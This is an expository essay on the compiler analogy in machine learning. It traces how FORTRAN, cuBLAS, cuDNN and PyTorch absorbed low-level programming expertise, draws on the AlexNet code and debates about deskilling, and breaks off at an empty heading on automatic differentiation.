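# The compiler analogy in machine learning: how far tools replace low-level expertise, and which skills stay scarce

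## What the compiler analogy says about machine learning

A compiler is a program that translates code into a lower-level language while preserving its meaning. Before compilers, programmers wrote the processor's instructions themselves, either as numbers or in assembly language, where each line stands for roughly one instruction. Since IBM released FORTRAN in 1957, most programmers have written formulas and loops and let the compiler generate the instructions.

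Machine learning has similar layers. A researcher who trains a neural network describes it in a few lines of Python, and other people's software turns those lines into work for a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many thousands of small calculations at once. The compiler analogy is the claim that this software will leave knowledge of GPUs to a few specialists, as compilers did with knowledge of machine instructions, and free everyone else to work on something else. Many people now extend the claim to rented models and to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human help. The skill at stake is low-level expertise, which covers the layers close to the machine, such as instructions, the movement of data through memory, and GPU code.

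### One line of PyTorch, from top to bottom

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. To multiply a matrix A of M rows and K columns by a matrix B of K rows and N columns, a computer fills each cell of the result with a sum of K products:

C[i,j] = A[i,1]·B[1,j] + A[i,2]·B[2,j] + … + A[i,K]·B[K,j]

The product of an M × K matrix and a K × N matrix has M × N cells, each needing about K multiplications and K additions, so computing it takes about 2MNK operations. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, that is two billion. In PyTorch, the programmer writes the whole computation as `torch.matmul(a, b)`.

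PyTorch is a framework, a library for describing, training and running neural networks. Red Hat (2026) traces what happens to this line when both matrices are stored on an Nvidia GPU. Python passes the call to C++ code. A wrapper records the operation so that PyTorch can later compute the derivatives needed for training. A dispatcher then reads a label on the matrices that identifies the chip, and looks up the routine registered for that chip. PyTorch's developers write this layer with the help of a code generator, which produces the connecting code for more than 2,000 operations from entries in a single registry file.

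The framework leaves all matrix multiplication to the GPU maker's linear algebra library, which is cuBLAS on Nvidia GPUs and hipBLAS on AMD GPUs. This routing takes time. Carmody (2025), in *PyTorch model(x) to GPU*, profiled a toy network and recorded about 44 times as much CPU time as GPU time for its matrix layers. With large matrices, the arithmetic takes far longer than the routing.

Nvidia's engineers write cuBLAS, a closed-source library of kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation on a GPU or similar chip. Modal's *What is cuBLAS?* explains that the library holds many kernels, each tuned for particular data types, matrix sizes and GPU designs. cuBLAS picks a kernel for every call using a recommender system that Nvidia trained on timings from a large number of matrix multiplications. In an example from Nvidia's *Introducing Grouped GEMM APIs in cuBLAS and More Performance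 Updates*, the chosen kernels reach 93% of the best available speed on average.

Most of the expertise is in the kernels. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Taha, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes a four-line kernel for Nvidia's B200 GPU in which each thread computes one cell of the result. It ran at 5 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's own library, cuBLAS, reaches 1,763 trillion on the same chip, which has a theoretical peak of 2,250 trillion. Taha, Liu and Wang work for Modular, which makes a rival to Nvidia's programming tools, but an earlier test by an independent programmer also found a large gap. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* (Boehm, 2022) starts with a simple kernel at 1.3% of cuBLAS's speed and takes a series of rewrites to get close to 95%. The starting gap was smaller than on the B200 partly because Boehm worked at a precision where cuBLAS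 did not use tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix in one instruction.

The fast kernels compute the same sums as the slow ones but move data differently. They cut the matrices into tiles that fit into the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and fetch the next tile while the chip is still working on the current one.

The multiplication is compiled in the strict sense only below the level of the kernel. Nvidia's compiler translates a kernel from C++ into PTX, and an assembler translates the PTX into the binary instructions of one particular GPU. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that instruction sets differ between generations of GPU, so PTX is written for an imaginary processor and the final translation can wait until the program runs. An application compiled in 2018 can therefore run on a GPU from 2025.

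Nvidia considers hand-written PTX unnecessary for most developers, except in inner loops that run billions of times. It says that CUTLASS, its own collection of templates for building matrix kernels, includes "a good deal of hand-written PTX". CloudRift's *Surfacing a 60% performance bug in cuBLAS* identifies CUTLASS-family kernels among those that cuBLAS runs on recent GPUs. So nearly seventy years after FORTRAN, a person who types `torch.matmul` may well be running assembly code that a specialist wrote by hand.

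### The analogy and its four questions

Harvard Edge's *ML Frameworks*, a chapter of a textbook on machine learning systems, states the analogy directly, comparing the role of a framework in machine learning to that of a compiler in ordinary programming. A compiler for the language C decides which values to keep in the processor's registers and in what order to issue instructions. Similarly, a framework decides which operations to join into one kernel, when to reuse memory and which device runs each operation. According to the chapter, a programmer in 1979 had to know a machine's caches, registers and vector units to make full use of it for matrix multiplication, but by 2016 could reach the hardware's peak performance with one line of Python and none of that knowledge.

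The analogy also applies to how people divide their labour. A data analyst can query a database without knowing how it stores or searches its records, while a much smaller group of engineers improves the storage and search. If machine learning divides labour in the same way, specialists will maintain the underlying systems and far more people, perhaps including some who cannot program, will build things with them. Abstraction makes this possible in both fields by providing an interface that lets people use a layer of a system without knowing how it works inside.

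The analogy is loose here because a call to `torch.matmul`, at least in PyTorch's default mode, looks up a prewritten routine rather than compiling anything. A compiler accepts programs its developers never saw, whereas a library covers only the operations and chips its developers wrote routines for, so each new operation or chip requires more expert work. Modern frameworks also contain compilers, as Harvard Edge points out, but much of what looks like automation in machine learning is code that specialists wrote by hand.

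If the compiler analogy holds for machine learning, tools will match what an expert would produce by hand, their users will be able to ignore the layer beneath, the need for specialists in that layer will fall, and other skills will become scarce instead. Each of these four predictions can fail while the others hold.

An ordinary PyTorch user gets matrix multiplication code hundreds of times faster than the obvious kernel with no effort, but an expert with one fixed problem can still do better. *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell*, a guide from the JAX framework, builds a kernel in stages, starting at 59% of cuBLAS's performance and ending at about 110%. Experts also wrote cuBLAS, but they had to serve every case at once, while the guide's kernel is tuned for one. The gain of about 10% is small beside the factor of 350 between cuBLAS and the four-line kernel,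 though whether it is worth the work depends on how many GPUs run the code.

Two terms from economics help explain where scarcity moves. Commoditisation happens when a product or skill becomes interchangeable and cheap, so it no longer earns a premium. A complement is a good that becomes more valuable when another good gets cheaper. The programmer Joel Spolsky connected the two in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002). When flights to Miami become cheaper, for example, more people fly there and demand for hotel rooms rises. Because of this effect, he argued, "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A chip company may give away good software partly because it makes the company's chips more valuable.

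Spolsky was writing about products, but his reasoning also applies to skills. Products have substitutes as well as complements, and demand for a product falls when a substitute gets cheaper, as demand for beef does when chicken is discounted. A free matrix multiplication routine is a substitute for the programmer who would have written one, and a complement to the researcher who has ideas for new models and needs a way to run them. For a kernel specialist, it can be both. cuBLAS takes over the routine part of the job, but the growth in machine learning that it makes possible also brings in unusual operations that no library covers yet. Economic theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

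### A smaller share or a smaller number

People who say that compilers made low-level skill rare often confuse a fall in the share of programmers who need it with a fall in the number who do. If the profession grows fast enough, the share can shrink for years while the number rises.

The profession has in fact grown fast. SlashData's *The Global Developer Population 2017* (2017) put the number of software developers in the world at just under 15 million in the middle of that year. The same firm's estimate for the third quarter of 2025, in SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025), is 48.4 million. Both are survey-based estimates with a good deal of uncertainty, but they will do for an illustration. The shares in this table are invented:

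| | Developers | Share with low-level skill | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 15 million | 3% | 450,000 |
| 2025, share falls to a third | 48.4 million | 1% | 484,000 |
| 2025, share falls to a sixth | 48.4 million | 0.5% | 242,000 |

In the middle row, the share of developers with the skill falls to a third of its starting value, yet 34,000 more people have it. A student deciding what to learn and a company trying to hire would interpret that row quite differently. With these totals, the number of specialists falls only if their share drops below about 0.93%, or 31% of its starting value. Evidence that most developers never touch a layer is therefore little help in judging whether the layer employs fewer people than it used to.

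Scale also raises the value of each specialist. Taha and colleagues profiled Llama 8B, a small language model from Meta, and found that various kinds of matrix multiplication took over 83% of its running time. If a specialist cuts that part by 10%, the whole model runs in about 8% less time (0.83 × 0.10), which would save millions for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on running models. One improved kernel can serve every user of a library, so few people are needed to write it. That same reach justifies paying those people a great deal and employing more of them to pursue gains that would once have been too small to justify the work.

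### The law of leaky abstractions

Spolsky also made the standing objection to the idea that users can ignore the layer beneath. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), he wrote, "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." An abstraction leaks when something in the hidden layer affects the user anyway. One of his examples is SQL, a language for querying databases in which users describe the result they want and leave the procedure to the database. Yet some queries run thousands of times slower than others with the same meaning. On some database servers, asking for records where a = b and b = c was dramatically slower than also stating that a = c, which already follows. Because the two queries mean the same thing, users have to look at the procedure to explain or fix the difference in speed.

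Spolsky wrote that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", because a programmer who knows only the upper layer is stuck whenever it fails to hide the details below it. He thought that better tools were, on the whole, making it harder to become a proficient programmer.

Matrix multiplication is also a leaky abstraction, because its speed depends on details that the Python code does not show. Nvidia's tensor cores reach full speed only when the dimensions of the matrices are multiples of eight, and according to Harvard Edge, breaking the alignment rules can cut a multiplication from over 90% of the chip's peak speed to roughly 30%. A dimension of 1,000 satisfies the rule and 1,001 does not, but the line of Python looks the same for both. Speed also depends on which kernel the cuBLAS library chooses. CloudRift found that on one recent workstation GPU, cuBLAS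 used an old kernel for small matrices that reached only 32% of the relevant arithmetic capacity, while its newer kernels reached 64% to 73% on larger ones. cuBLAS lets programmers try alternative kernels and keep the fastest, but PyTorch's multiplication did not expose that option when Nvidia described it. The numbers in the matrices also affect the speed, which led the makers of JAX to warn readers against any benchmark that does not specify them.

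These leaks all slow the program without changing its answer. Programmers working a layer further down face more serious failures. Anyone who calls cuBLAS directly must remember that it expects matrices stored column by column, a convention inherited from FORTRAN, while C and Python programs usually store them row by row. Modal calls this the most common source of error in using the library. PyTorch handles the conversion, which shows that an abstraction can hide one low-level detail completely while still exposing others.

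Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes a reply to Spolsky that calls his law "overly dogmatic" and, where true, irrelevant, because large programs would be impossible to maintain without abstractions. The reply is fair up to a point. The law that every abstraction leaks somewhere does not establish how often leaks occur or how much harm they do, and a slowdown that a student would never notice may cost a company with ten thousand GPUs a fortune. Nor does the law imply that every user must learn the lower layer. Spolsky advised against hiring programmers who know only the high-level tool, since each leak stops their work. But a team can also manage with one member who can investigate the lower layer, and if the fault is in cuBLAS, a single fix by Nvidia solves the problem for everyone.

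## FORTRAN, the first compiler to rival hand-written code

FORTRAN is the original case behind the compiler analogy. IBM released it in April 1957 for the 704, a large scientific computer, after about three years of work by a small group under the programmer John Backus. It was not the first compiler, but its output could compete with code written by an expert. J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had a compiler translating algebra at MIT by early 1954, and in his 1978 talk *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus names three more that were running before FORTRAN's release. Laning and Zierler's system slowed the computer about tenfold, and the makers of the other three did not try to optimise their output.

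### What programming cost in 1954

In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) traces the project to the cost of programming. A computer centre in 1954 usually spent at least as much on its programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. By Backus's upper estimate, preparing programs accounted for three quarters of the combined cost, made up of all the spending on programmers and half the spending on the computer. He expected this share to grow as computers became cheaper, and in late 1953 he wrote to his manager, Cuthbert Hurd, to propose a remedy.

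Programmers had already tried to make their work easier with what they called automatic programming systems. Most of these simulated a more convenient computer. The machines of the early 1950s generally had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers by storing each as digits and a scale. Many also lacked index registers, which hold an offset that the machine applies to the address in an instruction. The simulated computer provided both in software. Backus had helped produce one such system, Speedcoding, for the earlier IBM 701. By his account, these systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten.

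Before the 704, programs spent much of their time in floating-point subroutines, so handling loops and addresses well made little difference. The 704 had index registers and did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, which left inefficiencies with "nowhere to hide", as Backus put it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a floating-point operation takes 100 units of time in software, and that finding its operands takes 10 units in expert code and 30 in clumsy code. The clumsy program then takes 130 units against 110, or 18% longer. If hardware cuts the arithmetic to 10 units, the clumsy program takes 40 units against 20, or twice as long.

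He believed that if FORTRAN's code ran only half as fast as handwork in its first months, customers might well reject it. Figures that he published later show why. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that programming and debugging by hand usually made up half to three quarters of the total cost of solving a problem, and that FORTRAN cut this part to about a quarter of what it had been. If the rest of the cost is running time, the total for a problem that costs 100 by hand comes to:

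| Share spent on programming and debugging by hand | Code as fast as handwork | Half as fast | One fifth as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 113 | 263 |
| 75% | 44 | 69 | 144 |

If FORTRAN's compiled code had run at half the speed of hand-written code, a centre in the top row would have paid more to use FORTRAN than to write code by hand. At a fifth of the speed, which was typical of the older systems, both centres would have lost money by switching to FORTRAN.

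### Finding A(I,J) without multiplying

Backus's group therefore treated designing the language as the easy part and put its effort into the translator. The hardest work was handling arrays, which are tables of numbers. In FORTRAN, A(I,J) means the number in row I and column J of table A. The computer's memory is one long line of numbered cells, so the program has to convert the row and column into a cell number, called an address.

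Suppose that A has 20 rows and 20 columns, that the program stores it one column after another, and that A(1,1) is in cell 1000. Each column takes up 20 cells, so:

address of A(I,J) = 1000 + (I − 1) + 20 × (J − 1)

A(3,5) is then in cell 1000 + 2 + 80 = 1082, and its neighbour A(3,6) is in cell 1000 + 2 + 100 = 1102. (FORTRAN actually stored arrays backwards in memory, which changes the signs and nothing else.)

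A program that adds up row 3 could use this formula for each of the 20 numbers, multiplying every time. A good programmer would see that neighbours in a row are always 20 cells apart, so the program can find cell 1002 once and then keep adding 20 to get 1022, 1042 and so on. This replaces 20 multiplications with 19 additions. The program can move down a column the same way, adding 1 each time.

To use the same trick, the compiler had to establish that I and J were changing in regular steps there. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller, who wrote this section of the compiler, decided it was impractical to trace every way a program might change a subscript, so they relied on the DO statement, FORTRAN's command for repeating a stretch of program while a variable counts upwards. If a DO controlled the subscripts, the compiler generated additions. Otherwise it generated instructions to recalculate the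 address from the new values.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) gives the general rule for three subscripts, using the reference A(2\*I+1, 4\*J+3, 6\*K+5) as an example. If the array's first two dimensions are d₁ and d₂, raising K by n moves the reference by 6 × d₁ × d₂ × n cells. If both dimensions are 10, raising K by 1 moves the reference 600 cells, and the program adds that constant without using I or J.

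Nelson and Ziller's section of the compiler went further by moving calculations out of inner loops, where the program would have repeated them needlessly. It also recognised when two nested loops could be treated as one. For example, a program that reads the 20 by 20 table column by column visits cells 1000 to 1399 in order, so a single counter can replace two. The number of cases to analyse grew exponentially with the number of subscripts, so the group allowed no more than three.

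### Sharing out three index registers

The compiler also had to decide which offsets to keep in the 704's three index registers. A real program might use a dozen combinations of subscripts, each with its own offset. To use an offset that was not in a register, the program had to load it from memory, sometimes after saving the one it replaced. Nelson and Ziller had meant to solve this problem as well but found it too hard to do optimally alongside everything else.

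Backus suggested pretending that the 704 had unlimited index registers and letting later sections of the compiler fit the result into the three it actually had. Lois Haibt wrote the section that estimated how often each part of the program would run. It divided the program into basic blocks, stretches of code with one entrance and one exit, and simulated the flow between them, using random numbers to choose which way each branch went. The programmer could improve the estimate with a FREQUENCY statement, which told the compiler how likely each branch was.

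Sheldon Best, on loan from MIT, wrote the section of the compiler that assigned the registers. It began with the busiest path through the program and kept track of what each of the three registers would contain. When an instruction needed an offset that none of them held, the compiler searched ahead for the register whose contents the program could best do without. Suppose the registers hold P, Q and R, and the program now needs S and will then use P, Q and R in that order. The compiler should give up R, whose next use is furthest away. According to Backus, Best's policy for code without branches was the one Laszlo Belady proved optimal about ten years later. Because the busiest paths came first, most of the remaining loading and saving ended up in parts of the program that seldom ran.

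The programmers who wrote the compiler had trouble recognising its output. The same DO statement might produce no instructions in one program and several scattered groups of them in another. Backus recalled studying the output for mistakes, only to find that it was correct and that the compiler had rearranged much of a program to save one instruction. In 1954 the group had predicted that FORTRAN might apply techniques that a human coder "would have neither the time nor inclination to derive or apply". An expert could in principle have done all of this by hand, but few would have done it for every loop.

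Most of the compiler's code was there to make the programs it produced run fast. By Backus and colleagues' figures, its six sections totalled about 24,000 instructions, of which 14,000 were in the three that dealt with array references and index registers. Alan Perlis, whose IT compiler for a smaller IBM machine was running before FORTRAN, used to say in talks that he could not understand why FORTRAN had taken 25 man-years (IBM's own figure was 18) when one of his graduate students had written an IT compiler in a summer. Backus was annoyed and thought Perlis had missed the problem of optimisation. Comparing the time spent on the two compilers gives a rough idea of how much more work it took to match an expert's code than merely to translate.

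### How fast it was, and who used it

The group's first published result was for a single job. A programmer took a one-day course, wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and had the 704 compile them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong results, but the programmer found the faulty statement by studying the output, corrected it, and got the right answer. He estimated that hand-coding the job might have taken three days, plus debugging, and that the program would not have run appreciably faster. Backus and colleagues warned that a single job chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure of the system.

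By a year later, the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, had found from careful cost records that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. Cost per instruction would be a misleading measure if the compiler produced needlessly long programs, but Backus reported that they were about as long as hand-written ones and that users had found them to run at about the same speed.

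That sentence is the main evidence that FORTRAN matched hand-written code, and it is weaker than the story's fame suggests. Backus published no table of timings and was reporting users' impressions of his own product. The best support for the claim is that customers, who paid heavily for every hour of computer time, kept using the compiler.

George Ryckman supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories when FORTRAN arrived. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, he recalled that within eight months it made up 40% of the laboratories' load on the 704. Studies there found that FORTRAN reduced the effort of programming and coding by a factor of five to ten. Once the costs of compiling and debugging were included, the saving was 2.5 to 1.

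Use elsewhere grew at a similar pace. In an April 1958 survey of 26 sites with a 704, over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Many used it for 80% or more, particularly the newer sites, which presumably had fewer old programs to keep running. By that autumn some 60 sites with 66 machines were equipped for FORTRAN, and reports at the time indicated that it was producing more than half of their machine instructions. Retellings tend to inflate these figures. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the AI That Scared Programmers*, presents them as a survey finding about all code on IBM computers, but they cover only the 704, an expensive scientific model.

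In 1978, Backus was asked why a sceptical audience had taken up FORTRAN so quickly. He answered that "mainly it was economics", but made an exception for customers whose problems FORTRAN did not handle well (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

### The "priesthood" and its reasons

In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks about FORTRAN to customers who had ordered a 704. They hoped to hear objections and requests but got almost none, because most of the audience did not expect the compiler to work.

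In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus blamed the culture of the trade. He wrote that many programmers had come to see themselves as a "priesthood guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed small aids that spared them clerical work, but reacted with hostility and derision to plans to open programming to more people. He quoted a 1954 article by J. H. Brown and John Carr, who reported that many professional users opposed even letting people enter numbers in decimal.

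His main example is the neglect of Laning and Zierler's compiler, which programmers hardly mentioned in print for years. But Backus also observes in the same essay that an elegant system for a one-of-a-kind machine could stay obscure while a clumsy one for a popular machine spread, which suggests a more ordinary explanation. Laning and Zierler's compiler ran only on MIT's Whirlwind computer, so programmers elsewhere could not use it. Those at MIT had a good reason to avoid it, because it ran programs at a tenth of the normal speed.

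The sceptics also had experience of automatic programming systems, and every one they had met was slow. Some promoters gave talks, which Backus called "snake oil", claiming that their system had an almost human understanding of its users' needs, when it turned out to be a clerical aid full of exceptions. FORTRAN's promoters were not much more careful. They wrote in 1954 that it should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", and told customers it would be finished in about six months, an estimate they kept giving for two years. Backus admits that the group's promise of efficient code was "more of faith than of knowledge". By 1978 he thought the doubts had been "not really unreasonable".

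The timing suggests that most of the resistance was about speed. Interest picked up in early 1957, as soon as the complete compiler began producing programs, and a year later nearly every site in the survey was using it for something. Programmers who mainly wanted to protect their status would have had more to fear from a fast compiler than from a slow one. Some resistance continued despite the evidence. J. A. N. Lee, who chaired the 1978 session, admitted to steadfastly resisting algebraic languages as late as 1959. According to an account quoted in *Anecdotal Fortran*, a discussion among present-day users, a few people at every site claimed to write better code in assembly language. Some of them were probably right, since an expert could still write a faster version of a particular program even if compiled code generally ran at "about the same speed" as hand-written code.

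### What users still had to know

IBM promised in the first manual "a considerable reduction in the training required to program", and largely delivered it. Courses of one to three days were enough to teach people who had never programmed. They could write correct programs without knowing about index registers, and usually find their mistakes without reading machine code, although the error messages were hard to understand. Ryckman recalled that the compiler reported a missing parenthesis as a "nonzero level reduction".

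Writing fast programs took more knowledge. The group's preliminary report of 1954 closed with advice on helping the compiler. Users should build loops with DO, because the compiler would not produce the best code for loops made from other statements. If a program used the product a\*b in several places, they should write a\*b\*c as (a\*b)\*c, so that the compiler would calculate a\*b only once. In both cases two programs with the same meaning ran at different speeds, as with Spolsky's database queries. These leaks were small enough to explain in two pages of a manual, and a user who ignored them still got the right answer.

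Occasionally someone had to look beneath FORTRAN, at the compiler and the hardware. *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II*, McJones's archive of documents from the project, records that IBM's engineer at Lockheed Aircraft obtained the compiler's source listing on microfilm to trace a hardware fault.

### Where assembly language survived

FORTRAN took over scientific calculation first. Programmers kept writing assembly for jobs that the language could not express or that its compiler handled badly.

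FORTRAN was made for numbers, so working with single bits was awkward. Backus gives the example of a routine that reads a 36-bit word one bit at a time and fills an array according to what it finds. In an experimental version called FORTRAN III, programmers could use assembly instructions to shift the bits and FORTRAN to manage the loop and the array. But those instructions worked only on the 704 and its close relatives, and Backus remarked that this feature ensured FORTRAN III would not outlast the machine. FORTRAN II, released in 1958, had a more durable arrangement that let programmers divide a job into separately compiled parts. Backus and Heising (1964) explain in *FORTRAN* that programmers could write a part in assembly where FORTRAN was unsatisfactory or inconvenient.

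Business data processing was further behind. Backus wrote in 1958 that the existing business languages were often too rigid, and that business users needed speed even more than scientists did and would find it harder to get. The compilers themselves were written in assembly language. The final FORTRAN II compiler for the 704 survives as three volumes of assembly listing.

FORTRAN first changed what assembly programmers worked on. By late 1958 the compiler was producing more than half of the 704's instructions, but people still wrote most of the rest, and the number of machines was growing. Assembly was no longer the normal way to write a whole program, and programmers used it for particular parts instead.

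### Compiler writing as a new specialism

Some of the expertise that ordinary users no longer needed moved into the compiler group. Backus had to borrow some of the experts from other organizations. Best came from MIT, and Roy Nutt, who wrote the input and output routines, remained an employee of United Aircraft and travelled to New York two or three times a week.

The group was also fragile because only one to three people wrote each section, inventing the methods as they went. By late 1956, a few months before the release, Best had returned to MIT with his section not fully debugged. His colleagues David Sayre and Richard Goldberg had to study and diagram it until they understood it well enough to finish debugging it.

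Later compilers did not keep all the skill that the group had built into the first one. Backus's team moved on to other research at the end of 1958, and another IBM department took over. The new developers wanted a single FORTRAN IV compiler that would both run quickly and optimise well. Backus had urged them to build two, and he judged that the single compiler produced worse code than FORTRAN II's. By his account, no compiler matched the original treatment of loops and arrays until the middle or late 1960s, when Frances Allen and John Cocke's work on optimisation came into use. Each new machine and language needed specialists again, and demand for them grew quickly. In the late 1950s IBM's applied programming department already had more than 120 programmers, spread over many machines.

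### Did FORTRAN deskill programmers?

The much larger group of professional programmers did not shrink either. General Motors' research laboratories had 15 to 20 full-time programmers before FORTRAN, and more requests than they could handle. Ryckman and his colleagues hoped that FORTRAN would make these programmers more productive and, more importantly, let engineers in other groups write their own programs. Both happened, and Ryckman estimated that the laboratories' computing workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have with assembly language alone. The savings per program became hard to measure because people put them into larger and more complicated programs.

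This is the complement effect that Spolsky described, at the scale of one laboratory. Cheaper coding made it worthwhile to compute things that nobody would have paid for before. Researchers at IBM were using FORTRAN to write a program that would prove theorems in geometry, and they expected it to reach about 16,000 machine instructions. People who used FORTRAN for such projects told Backus that doing them in machine code would be virtually impossible.

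Employers across the industry complained of a shortage of programmers. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, cites a *Fortune* article from March 1967, ten years after FORTRAN's release, headlined "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers". *Software as Labor Process*, by Ensmenger and Aspray, lists an acute shortage of programmers among the complaints that have accompanied software almost from the start. Such complaints don't show how many programmers were employed, and employers have an interest in making them, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that compilers were making programmers redundant.

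The sociologist Philip Kraft nevertheless argued in *Programmers and Managers* (1977) that managers had deliberately "de-skilled" programming to cut its cost and control programmers. He wrote that the key to profit was "making more of a product with fewer skilled, and therefore fewer expensive, workers". In the abstract of an article on the same theme, he lists high-level languages such as FORTRAN among the developments that made de-skilling easier, along with ready-made programs and structured programming, a set of rules for organising code.

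Kraft was right that employers hoped for this. A review of Ensmenger's book *The Computer Boys Take Over* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) describes how the industry presented the new languages as a way for scientists and business people to do without specialist programmers. One IBM advertisement for the language PL/I featured "Susie Meyer", who could use it happily with no programming experience.

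His critics disputed the motive. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra scorned the book in *A book review*, where he quotes Kraft's claim that nothing inherent in programming or computing had required the change, and inserts a "(sic!)". FORTRAN's history supports Dijkstra on this point, since its makers set out to solve a technical problem that was costing everyone money. Kraft himself conceded that the inventors of such methods had not intended to deskill anyone. But deskilling can happen without being intended, and the stronger objection to Kraft is that cheap labour did not replace skilled programmers. The General Motors engineers who learned FORTRAN gained a skill, and their work supplemented that of the existing programmers, who moved on to harder programs.

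Kraft's argument holds up better as a claim about independence than about skill or jobs. The best support for it comes from Backus, who did not object to automation. Backus wrote that a programmer in the early 1950s had a problem, a machine manual and his own ingenuity. By the 1970s, when Backus was writing, he saw programmers often under pressure from superiors who knew exactly how long a program should take, and much of their output depended on finding the right page in a six-inch-thick manual. Programmers also did not gain the protections of an established profession. According to the review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Ensmenger concludes that they are best seen as technicians, who combine formal education with craft knowledge and have no certification like that of doctors or lawyers.

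## From AlexNet's hand-written GPU code to PyTorch

In the 2010s, machine learning went through a change like the one FORTRAN brought, when software libraries took over GPU programming that researchers had been doing themselves. AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, illustrates the change well because programmers have rebuilt it with many later tools. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, wrote its GPU code by hand and spent about a year tuning the network. Today anyone can load a trained copy with one line of Python.

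AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

### Krizhevsky's program

The Computer History Museum released AlexNet's source code in March 2025, after five years of negotiation with Google, which owned it. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Ilya Sutskever persuaded his fellow student Alex Krizhevsky to take on the project because Krizhevsky was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs. Their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, said, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". Krizhevsky already had a program called cuda-convnet, which trained networks on small images.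 He extended it to use several GPUs and ran it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. The GPU parts were in CUDA, Nvidia's platform of languages, compilers and libraries for programming its GPUs.

A badly written GPU program could have lost the GPUs' speed advantage over an ordinary processor. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, part of an online textbook, estimates that training AlexNet took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The two GPUs could together perform at most 3.2 trillion operations per second, so at full speed they would have needed 2.3 days. Krizhevsky's code took five to six days, which means it ran at roughly 40% to 47% of the theoretical peak. At 5% of that peak, training would have taken 47 days, longer than an ordinary processor of the time would have needed at its own full speed.

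Jikguard's *AlexNet, the AI model that started it all, released in source code* (2025) gives the size of the released folder as about 200 kilobytes. At 35 to 40 characters a line, that is between 5,000 and 6,000 lines of CUDA, C++ and Python. In the earlier version, Krizhevsky's *cuda-convnet* (2011), some files copy images and weights between main memory and the GPU, and others do matrix arithmetic or calculate the network's errors. To add a new kind of layer, a programmer had to write code to compute the layer and its derivatives, then add its name to a long chain of if-statements.

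Krizhevsky spared other people much of this work. Users of cuda-convnet could describe a network in a text file, with a few lines for each layer, and train it without writing any CUDA, so the program was already a small framework. But they still had to deal with the hardware. According to the project page, cuda-convnet required a GPU from Nvidia's Fermi generation, and users had to compile the program themselves. The text file also included a setting called partialSum that affected only how efficiently the GPU calculated one set of derivatives. The best value depended on the network, and users had to find it by trial and error. In 2014 Krizhevsky released a second version, partly to make training faster on the next generation of GPUs.

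### Nvidia takes over the kernels

Most of AlexNet's arithmetic is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each stop. In PyTorch's version of the network, the first layer has 64 filters. Each covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights, and stops at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. If a program copies the pixels under each position into one row of a table, a single matrix multiplication computes the whole layer:

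(3,025 × 363) · (363 × 64) → 3,025 × 64

This takes about 141 million operations per image. But neighbouring positions overlap, so the copying turns an image of 150,528 numbers into a table of 1,098,075, and the program has to move seven times as much data through memory.

Caffe, a framework that the University of California, Berkeley released in 2013, originally handled convolution this way. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library of kernels for convolution and other common neural network operations. Its convolution kernels build the table one piece at a time in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, without ever storing the whole table. Nvidia's engineers reported that Caffe ran a standard model 36% faster with cuDNN.

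Until then, people who wanted fast convolutions often used Krizhevsky's. *3x faster convolutions in Theano* (2014) explains how users of Theano, a framework from the University of Montreal, could call his kernels instead of Theano's own. The change took only a few extra lines of Python, but users had to make sure their data had the memory layout the kernels required.

Nvidia's library did not beat the expert at once. *convnet-benchmarks*, a set of timings by Soumith Chintala, who later co-created PyTorch, compares libraries on one training step of AlexNet with 128 images. The times are in milliseconds:

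| Library | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuDNN, second release | 70 | 161 | 231 |
| cuda-convnet2 | 42 | 135 | 177 |
| TensorFlow, using a later cuDNN | 26 | 55 | 81 |

Krizhevsky's second version, *cuda-convnet2* (2014), took 23% less time than cuDNN's second release. A later cuDNN release, used by TensorFlow, was more than twice as fast as his code. Krizhevsky's kernels also left room for improvement, and the project page credits Anker Guo of Tencent with speeding up the convolutions by 50% for batches of 32 images and 10% for batches of 128. Nvidia could pay a team to keep finding such gains on each new chip, so researchers no longer had much reason to compete on standard convolutions.

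### Automatic differentiation

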